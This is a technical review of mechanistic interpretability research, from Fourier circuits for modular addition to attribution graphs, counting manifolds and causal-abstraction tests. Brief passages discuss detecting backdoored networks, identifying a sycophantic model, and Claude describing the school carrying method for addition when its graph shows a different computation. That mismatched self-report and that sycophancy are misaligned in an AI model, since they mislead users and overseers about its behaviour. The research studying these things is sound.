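The second factor is the Clock score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is close to zero when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other on the circle. In the example with *p* = 7, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 give the answer 2. At frequency 1, this answer scores 0.90 for the first pair but 0.22 for the second. At frequency 2, it scores 0.62 for the first and 0.90 for the second. A network that uses the Pizza algorithm therefore needs several frequencies to handle all pairs reliably.

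Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on the network with fixed attention, keeping only one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. In an ordinary transformer, the right answer's score depended much less on the distance between *a* and *b* than it did with fixed attention, as the Clock formula predicts. As the researchers gradually let attention vary more with the input, networks switched quite sharply from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern. In wider networks, attention had to vary more before the switch occurred.

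These two algorithms did not explain all the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the input numbers on clean circles. Others arranged them along lines or twisted curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later analysis.

### Whether networks really use the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks, grouped the feedforward neurons by frequency, and examined each group's summed inputs before the rectifier. If the attention heads had already added the angles, these values would form a circle. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle do, and two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

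The same was true of hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They found a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring), in networks that receive the vectors for *a* and *b* side by side. A torus keeps the two angles separate, and the disc is a flattened projection of it, so they regard the torus and the disc as versions of one solution.

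This result casts doubt on Nanda and colleagues' claim that the attention heads do much of the multiplication. A disc suggests that the heads mainly add the two vectors and that the feedforward neurons compute the products. Most of the earlier evidence holds wherever the multiplication happens, including the output scores, the key frequencies and the effects of removing those frequencies. Zhong and colleagues also found a difference between the output scores of their two networks, but networks can differ at the output even if their computations begin in the same way.

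### From addition to other groups

Addition modulo *p* is a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them that satisfies a few conditions. The permutations of five items also form a group. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order can matter.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks learn all such tasks in the same way, by representing each element as a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which gives the algorithm described above. The evidence was much stronger for addition than for other groups. The proposed formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in the output scores of four networks trained on addition modulo 113. It explained only 46% to 68% in three networks trained on the rotations and reflections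 of a 59-sided polygon, and 59% in a network trained on permutations of five items.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) offered a rival account for permutations, based on sets called cosets. For example, all the permutations that move the first item to third place form a coset. In this account, the network detects which cosets the answer belongs to. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argued that both accounts left out much of the networks' internal structure, and combined them into a fuller one. Using the new account, the researchers proved lower bounds on accuracy for a large share of the networks, by a method that a later section describes. Many of the other networks turned out not to fit the account.

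### A common template

Cosets also suggest a way to unify the accounts of modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Many numbers meet either condition alone, but only 10 meets both.

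This exact method needs a modulus that splits into smaller factors (here 91 = 7 × 13), so it can't work for a prime such as 113. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency picks out a set of numbers with similar angles. For example, in the table for *p* = 7, the answers with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1, and 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2. Only 2, the right answer, is in both sets.

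The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs, if they are chosen at random, grows only with the logarithm of *p*. For *p* = 113, the formula implies that four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer scores at least 0.4 higher than every wrong one, which is consistent with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. McCracken and colleagues confirmed the logarithmic growth over a wide range of prime and composite moduli.

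The template deliberately leaves open how a network computes each set. This makes it easier for one description to cover so many networks, but someone who wanted to edit a particular network would still need to know its details. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input vectors are an exception, because they learn all of the roughly *p*/2 possible frequencies. Adding trainable vectors or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

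### Why training finds this solution

Showing that a network uses waves doesn't explain why training produced them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this question in a network with 512 hidden neurons and no attention, with *p* = 23. After training, each neuron had a single frequency. Its input weights formed a cosine wave with some shift φ, and its output weights formed a wave with shift 2φ. If the neuron squares its summed input, its contribution to the score for answer *c* is proportional to

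cos²(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) + 2cos(*wc* + 2φ) + cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is useful. The other two are errors that depend on φ, and they cancel when the network adds many neurons whose shifts are spread evenly around the circle. If all frequencies are equally represented, the total has a peak at the right answer and two false peaks half as high, at the remainders of 2*a* and 2*b*. For 5 + 4 with *p* = 7, the false peaks are at 3 and 1.

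The trained neurons actually used rectifiers, so the researchers tested whether squaring was a fair substitute. When they replaced the rectifier with *x*² or |*x*| after training, accuracy stayed at 100%. With *x* or *x*³, it fell to about 4%. Both *x*² and |*x*| give the same output for *x* and −*x*, unlike the other two functions, so the algorithm depends on the part of the rectifier that has this symmetry.

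Before training, every neuron contains a weak, random mixture of all the frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues proved that, with small starting weights and squared activations, the frequencies then compete within each neuron. A frequency grows faster if it starts out stronger and if its input and output shifts are already close to the relationship they have after training, so a small initial advantage grows until one frequency dominates. This explains how the random seed determines which frequency each neuron learns.

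Their analysis describes the weights as waves from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from the training data. For any fixed *a*, raising *b* by one raises the answer by one (or takes it from *p* − 1 back to 0), so the answer is *b* shifted by a fixed amount. Waves keep their shape under every such shift, so while the weights are small, training acts on each frequency almost independently.

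In this theory, a neuron's strongest frequency has to grow fast enough to pass a threshold set by weight decay. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of weight decay on data in which 10% of the training answers were random. Without it, the network memorised everything and got no test questions right. With a small amount, the network learned the rule but still memorised the random answers. With five times that amount, it learned the rule and ignored the random answers, and with ten times that amount, it failed to train.

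Other work has extended these theories. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that networks with squared activations learn the frequencies in steps. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) generalizes the analysis to arbitrary finite groups, where matrices can replace single frequencies.

Training also affects how many neurons carry out the algorithm. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Judging by the neurons' outgoing weights, a standard training method spread the work over the equivalent of about 154 neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal, the figure rose to 254. Both networks used waves in the same way, and their test accuracies were 99.8% and 97.6%, but they responded differently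 to damage and retraining. The network that used more neurons was more robust when the researchers deleted some of them, while the other learned subtraction about twice as fast.

### What made the task easy to reduce

Researchers had advantages here that they rarely have elsewhere. They could run the network on every possible input, so they did not have to worry about missing rare cases. The network had only one task, so they did not have to separate one circuit from many others. Most neurons used a single frequency, so sorting them by frequency divided the network into meaningful parts.

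The biggest advantage in interpreting the repeating patterns was that mathematicians already knew the right way to describe the problem. Waves naturally describe shifts around a circle, and the Fourier transform is a standard tool for finding them. The transform reduced thousands of unreadable weights to a few strong frequencies, which suggested the trigonometric identities.

Even with these advantages, Nanda and colleagues had to do a lot of manual work, and their measures of progress apply only to small networks trained on this task. Similar waves appear in large language models that do arithmetic, but the circuits for addition are only a small part of a network that does many other things.

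## Large language models and game-playing networks: partial explanations

A large language model uses the same layers to add numbers, translate, write code and answer questions about history. Researchers have therefore explained individual behaviours, usually only in part. Addition has received the most attention, and three groups have given different accounts of it.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the kind of waves that Nanda and colleagues had found in networks trained on modular addition. They tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

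After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for different numbers contained waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, along with a direction that rose steadily with the number. The researchers added a wave with a period of 100 and fitted this formula:

*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here *h*(*a*) is the model's vector for the number *a*, and *C* is a matrix fitted to the data. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so the whole shape is called a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model would rotate one helix by the other, as in the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows.

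| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The straight part of the helix separates 95 from 195. The shorter periods help distinguish neighbouring numbers, which are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 but only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, where a small error could turn 95 into 94.

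To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the one the helix formula gives for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's own vector for the right number and 6.13 when they used only the nine directions that capture the most variation. The formula did worse than those nine directions on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the model's vectors probably contain other information that these tasks use.

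In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the two helices to the final position. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

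The researchers could not isolate the calculation that layers 14 to 18 use to combine the two helices, though they suspect it uses trigonometric identities. The sum's helix also had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, than in the other two.

### A collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) started from individual neurons. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using only problems the models answered correctly.

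Activation patching identified the components that matter in Llama3-8B. With all other components fixed at their average values, these recovered 96% of the right answer's score. In the later feedforward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for a high score.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One responds to subtraction problems whose answers are between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 120 to 160. 158 is the only number whose score all three raise, so the model can answer 226 − 68 correctly even though no single neuron computes the answer.

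Nikankin and colleagues listed such rules and assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that most activated the neuron overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. They could assign 91% of the most important neurons this way. Removing all the neurons assigned to one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. If several rules support each answer, that would explain why accuracy didn't fall further.

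The 96% figure shows that the researchers found the right components, not that their rules fully describe what those components do. The rules also only weakly explain the model's mistakes. On problems the model gets wrong, the neurons' combined support for the right answer was a little weaker, even though slightly more neurons applied on average. The researchers had thought that too few rules might apply to these problems.

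### How to build an attribution graph

Both groups began with a particular kind of pattern in mind. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wanted a method that would suggest explanations without requiring a guess in advance. Their attribution graphs show how a model gets from one particular prompt to one particular output. They build a graph in six steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the model's feedforward layers. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million latents.
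2. Run the original model on the prompt, and record where each attention head looks and how far the transcoder's output is from the real one.
3. Build a replacement model for this prompt. It uses the transcoder in place of the feedforward layers, keeps the recorded attention fixed, and adds the recorded errors back in so that its output matches the original's exactly.
4. Draw an arrow from each active latent to every later latent or output that it affects. The arrow's strength is the first latent's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two.
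5. Remove the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of latents and other nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Label the remaining latents, group similar ones by hand, and test the result by changing those latents in the original model.

Fixing the attention in step 3 makes step 4 simple, because each latent's input is then just a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the graph. If one latent has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 to another, it contributes 0.6 to the other's input.

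### Two paths to 95

For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has two main paths, which together give 95. One path estimates the size of the answer. Latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a latent for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a "6 + 9" latent, which leads to latents for sums ending in 5.

The researchers then reversed the activations of the latents for a final 6. This disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model output 98, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model output 91. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for two separate paths than for any exact rule about the last digit.

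Latents like "6 + 9" are necessary because one thresholded unit cannot detect a sum directly. Suppose a latent adds a contribution *f*(*x*) from the first number to a contribution *g*(*y*) from the second, and is active when the total is above zero. To detect sums of 5, it has to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so the following must be positive:

[*f*(1) + *g*(4)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(3)] = [*f*(1) + *g*(3)] + [*f*(2) + *g*(4)]

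At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the latent is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A model can avoid this problem by first recognising particular pairs and then combining them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the "6 + 9" latent is also active in text that never mentions addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers started in 1960, so the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" latents with "9 + 9" latents, the model's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

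Asking the model cannot replace this analysis, because the model may misdescribe how it got its answer. When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. But the graph for that answer again showed the two paths.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The table compares what each account covers. The percentages measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the accounts.

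| | Helix | Heuristics | Two paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an 18-layer research model |
| Problems | Addition of numbers up to 99 | Four operations on small whole numbers | Addition of numbers up to 99, with 36 + 59 traced in detail |
| Coverage | Fitted waves keep about 75% of the selected neurons' performance in GPT-J | Selected components recover 96% of the right answer's score, and rules fit 91% of the top neurons | No overall figure |
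| Main gap | How the two helices combine | What the unclassified neurons do, and why some answers are wrong | How the model decides where to attend |

Two of the models appear in both the helix and heuristics columns, so differences between models can't fully explain the different accounts. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to describe. A neuron that takes a wave with period 10 as input and has a high threshold will respond to numbers with certain last digits, while one that takes a wave with period 100 will respond to a range of numbers. Someone who studied only the neurons would see both as heuristics.

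Ameisen and colleagues broadly agree with the heuristics account and regard their two paths as high-precision and low-precision versions of the helix method. But they found important latents that waves do not describe well, such as ones for answers that begin with 9 or 95. The helix explanation is therefore incomplete, at least for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers still disagree about whether the model has an algorithm for addition. Nikankin and colleagues say it has a "bag of heuristics" instead, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say it uses the Clock algorithm. To settle this, researchers would need to know how the layers combine the two numbers. The lookup latents suggest Claude has memorised the one-digit addition table. However, a transcoder is made of thresholded units, so it might represent a smooth calculation as a table of cases.

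All three accounts also concern small numbers that the model reads as single tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it must also need a way to combine the digits.

### What the replacement model leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to the tokens it did. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of latents active on option B. It did not show how the model determined that 1945, the date next to that letter, was correct, which is what we would want explained.

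The transcoder also misses part of what the feedforward layers do. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model and no added errors, the replacement chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. These cases excluded tokens that the original predicted with high confidence. Adding the errors back makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the errors. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

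The standard graph also omits inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. Claude has latents for being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why Claude answered a question about a famous person has to include these suppressed latents.

Finally, the replacement model can produce the right output through different internal steps than the original. When the researchers made the same small change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged in subsequent layers. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones in the original model.

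Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one published example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and replacing the Texas latents with California ones changes the answer to Sacramento. The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account is true but incomplete.

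### Counting characters along a curve

A long list of latents can also make a simple variable hard to see. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed maximum line length. The model receives tokens, not a picture of the page, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare the count with the maximum and determine whether the next word will fit. On passages with limits from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted line breaks correctly by the third line.

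The researchers found ten latents for the character count. Each was active over a range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters, and the ranges overlapped. They then averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation between these averages, and in the space those directions span, the averages formed a single twisting curve. The latents marked positions along the curve, with two or three active at a time.

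The curve shows that several latents have overlapping ranges because they approximate a quantity that changes gradually. It also makes the comparison with the line length easier to understand, because we can describe it as one rotation instead of a separate interaction between latents for each combination of a count and a length.

A circle gives a simplified version. Suppose the model represents a count *c* by the angle *θc* and a line length *k* by the angle *θk*, where *θ* is a fixed angle per character. If an attention head rotates the count by a further *θd*, its match with the line length is

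cos(*θ*(*k* − *c* − *d*))

This is largest when *k* − *c* = *d*, meaning exactly *d* characters remain. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the model's more complicated curves in this way, with different offsets *d*. Together, these heads give a precise estimate of the space left. The model stores this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

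To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's directions in an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token should have been a line break, but hardly changed elsewhere. For a line of 42 characters, the researchers also replaced the position on the curve with the average position for other character counts. Changing only the curve's six directions changed whether the model broke the line.

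In an earlier measurement, a linear formula recovered the count from the activations very accurately (*R*² = 0.985). A linear formula can also recover a count stored along a curve, so this result could have wrongly suggested that the model stores the count along a straight line.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Three main directions were usually enough to represent the curve in these models, and the layers where the count was easiest to read came later than in Claude. Larger models were not always better at the task. Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% of line breaks correctly, while the larger GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7%. T-Tech did not test whether the models use the curve, but *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that removing three such directions sharply increased line-break errors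 at every line length tested.

The main limitation is that researchers have to know which variable to look for. They can sort text by character count and plot the averages, but they have no obvious way to do this for a concept such as sarcasm. Gurnee and colleagues found the count through the latents, after an attempt without them made little progress.

### Looking ahead in games and poems

Whether a chess move is good often depends on what will happen several moves later. A program can search the possible continuations explicitly, but a network that proposes a move in a single pass has to do any looking ahead within its layers. It might instead have learned which moves tend to be good in positions of a given type, without looking ahead.

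In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that processes each square of the board much as a language model processes a token. They replaced the activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly different position. In selected positions, replacing the activations on squares involved in later moves of the best continuation had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of the current move. They could also use the activations to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network clearly favored one line.

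The replacement experiment shows that the network uses information about later moves, but neither result shows that it compares many possible continuations, as a search program does.

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues used the same combination of evidence for a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They read the network's planned routes from its activations, then changed the activations to make it follow different routes.

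Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latent made the model write a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The intervention changed the final word only when the researchers applied it at the line break. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder misses some plans.

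### Language models that read weights

All of this takes experts' time, so some researchers have tried using language models for it. GPT-6 Astra's attempts to read game networks, described earlier, followed a 2026 report by Takehi and colleagues at MIT. The MIT group gave Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what the networks did, how to repair them, or how to write new ones.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) says that, according to the original report, Astra identified which game each of the four game-playing networks played and found exactly the attention heads that copy text in three small language models. It also repaired a failing driving network by changing 3.5% of its weights. But it could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user, until it could examine their attention on its own prompts. Most tests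 had one to four attempts, with no stated grading rules or controls.

Kundu repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks, and fixed the grading rules in advance. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained and included the right copying head in all 15 attempts on small language models. It was much worse at identifying those models' training data, answering "English" every time, though one had trained on English, one on Japanese in Roman letters and one on Python code. Unlike Astra, it identified the sycophantic model from the weights in all six attempts.

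Claude also raised a failing network's success rate on a simple driving task from 0% to 100% with one edit. However, every control network that Claude repaired or wrote from scratch implemented a textbook method, so Claude could succeed by putting in a solution it already knew, without understanding the one that training had produced.

Another experiment shows why a successful repair does not identify the cause of a fault. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, often repeats itself until it runs out of space. Astra traced this to one direction in two layers, and removing that direction raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude left the direction unchanged and raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% by making the model's choice of words more random and changing how readily the model wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. The extra randomness alone raised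 the score to about 21%.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested more directly whether Claude Opus 5.5 was reading the weights or recognising familiar datasets. Claude received the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and could not run the classifiers or use any tools. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of vehicles and animals, and found the output weights that separate vehicles from animals.

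Ahmed then moved the vehicle classes to different outputs. Claude still found the two groups in their new places, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, so every name it gave to the moved outputs was wrong. It also guessed CIFAR-10 when Ahmed had scrambled the weights, though with less confidence. It described a classifier of satellite images as one for animal photographs, and labeled one output "frog" when that output's main feature responded most to trees.

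Claude could do accurate calculations on the first and last layers, but Ahmed found no sign that it followed the computation through the middle of a network. Most of these results come from single attempts, and they do not show that Astra has the same limitation.

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read weights. When they asked it to calculate the result of a feedforward layer in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which it could reach without using the layer's weights. After they split the calculation into five steps and used ordinary code for the operations between them, the model predicted the outputs of unseen transformers with 99% accuracy, though these transformers had only about 2,000 parameters.

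They also trained a version to look for signs of backdoors, which make a network misbehave when a particular trigger appears. They trained it only on networks with harmless flaws, yet it caught 94% of one common kind of backdoor, while flagging 20% of clean networks at the same setting. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would have one. The model detects unusual patterns in the weights but does not explain what the backdoor does.

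## Testing whether the explanation matches the network

Many researchers stop once they have found a component that affects the behaviour they are studying. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue that this confuses finding a component with explaining what it does.

Researchers had found that the middle feedforward layers of a GPT model carry factual information. Hase and colleagues later showed that finding a fact in those layers does not mean that changing them will edit the fact effectively. Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers may have misjudged what the layers do because nobody had worked out the steps by which the model produces its answer. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits process speech, but they understood the parts of those circuits much better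 once they had a hypothesis about the steps of the computation.

Researchers can test a hypothesis about the steps by using it to predict what will happen when they change the network's internal states.

### Predicting the result of a swap

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can match its variables to places in the network so that changing a variable and changing the matching place always have matching effects. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a practical test. They illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* works through the same example:

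1. State the algorithm. Suppose the network first computes the partial sum *S* = *x* + *y* and then adds *z*.
2. Choose a place in the network, *L*, that might store *S*.
3. Run the algorithm on two inputs. For (1, 3, 5), *S* is 4 and the output is 9. For (4, 5, 6), *S* is 9 and the output is 15.
4. Run the algorithm on (1, 3, 5) again, but replace *S* with the 9 from the other input. The output is now 9 + 5 = 14, which is the prediction for the network.
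5. Run the network on (1, 3, 5), but replace the activations at *L* with those from (4, 5, 6). Check whether it outputs 14.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the prediction is right. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The table shows why one pair is not enough. In every row the network adds correctly without intervention, but *L* stores something different. The base input is always (1, 3, 5).

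| What *L* stores | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 14 | 14 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 13 |
| *x* | 12 | 12 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

The second swap, unlike the first, distinguishes a network that stores *y* + *z* from one that stores only *x*. Ablating *L* would show that *L* matters in each of the first four rows, but not which of those rows is correct.

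In general, let τ be the translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction if, for every input *x* and every change *i* that the translation covers,

τ(network's state on *x* after change *i*) = algorithm's state on τ(*x*) after change τ(*i*)

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable a separate group of units, as step 2 does.

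Geiger, Lu and colleagues used the method on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained difficult combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not". A network based on BERT, an early transformer, got 88% of the test examples right, while a recurrent network got 46%. Using the swaps, the researchers found that the BERT network partly followed an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, but they found no such structure in the recurrent network.

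### Learning which direction to swap

A swap can fail because the algorithm is wrong or because the researchers swapped the wrong thing. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that answers "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂
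*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

The answer is "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose we guess that *h*₁ stores the first input and *h*₂ the second. Running the network on (0, 1) with *h*₁ taken from (1, 1) should then give "true". But *h*₁ is now 0.60 and *h*₂ is still 0.94, so their sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

The hidden units contain both inputs, rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the hidden state back gives exactly *x*₁ as the first coordinate and *x*₂ as the second. If we swap the first coordinate and reapply the 20-degree rotation, the hidden activations become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as predicted.

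Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns the rotation from data. If *R* is the rotation and *D* selects the coordinates to swap, the new hidden state is

*h*_new = *R*⁻¹[(1 − *D*) *R* *h*_base + *D* *R* *h*_source]

The network finishes its computation from this state. DAS compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and uses gradient descent to adjust *R*, leaving the network's weights unchanged. Researchers then measure accuracy on pairs they did not use to train *R*. In the original method, they have to choose how many coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number too, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

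Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of items and reports whether the items are equal in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm that first checks whether each pair is equal predicted the result of every swap. They also got a perfect score on a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The algorithm for that task had a variable for whether one of the differing words implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal".

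The test gave perfect scores on both networks, but the language model had not yet worked out the relation between the two words at the point tested. The researchers could split the supposed variable into separate representations of the two words, and swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the test succeeded anyway. They could not split the equalities in the first network this way.

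### Resampling everything that should not matter

DAS usually tests one or two variables at a time. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a complete hypothesis by randomly making all the activation replacements that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, B checks the second and D combines the results, while component C and the third number are irrelevant. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows these replacements:

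- A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3.
- The second and third numbers that feed into A can come from any input, because only the first should affect it.
- C's activation can come from any input.

The procedure works backwards from the output, making many such replacements in the same run. If the network's performance drops, the hypothesis leaves out something that matters or treats different activations as equivalent.

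Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaces a component's activations with its activations on other inputs because this removes their connection to the current input but keeps their usual range and variation. Setting the activations to zero or to an average tests a different claim, that the network would work just as well without the component.

The researchers tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. They had already concluded that two heads check for an opening parenthesis at the start and equal numbers of each kind, while a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They scored this account on a scale where 100% is the network's normal loss and 0% is its loss with shuffled labels. It scored 88% with added details of how the first two heads get their information, 84% with details of the third head, and 72% with both.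 More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so they can fail in more ways.

A second experiment tested explanations of induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence it has seen before. If "AB" occurred earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the heads make "B" more likely. The usual simple explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers raised this to 86%, partly by revising the explanation so that the heads could match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

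However, a good score doesn't rule out every mistake. A hypothesis that the whole network matters allows no replacements that could hurt performance, so it passes trivially. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which one a component detects. A hypothesis can also score better by leaving out a component that hurts performance on the chosen examples. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to see whether the score changes.

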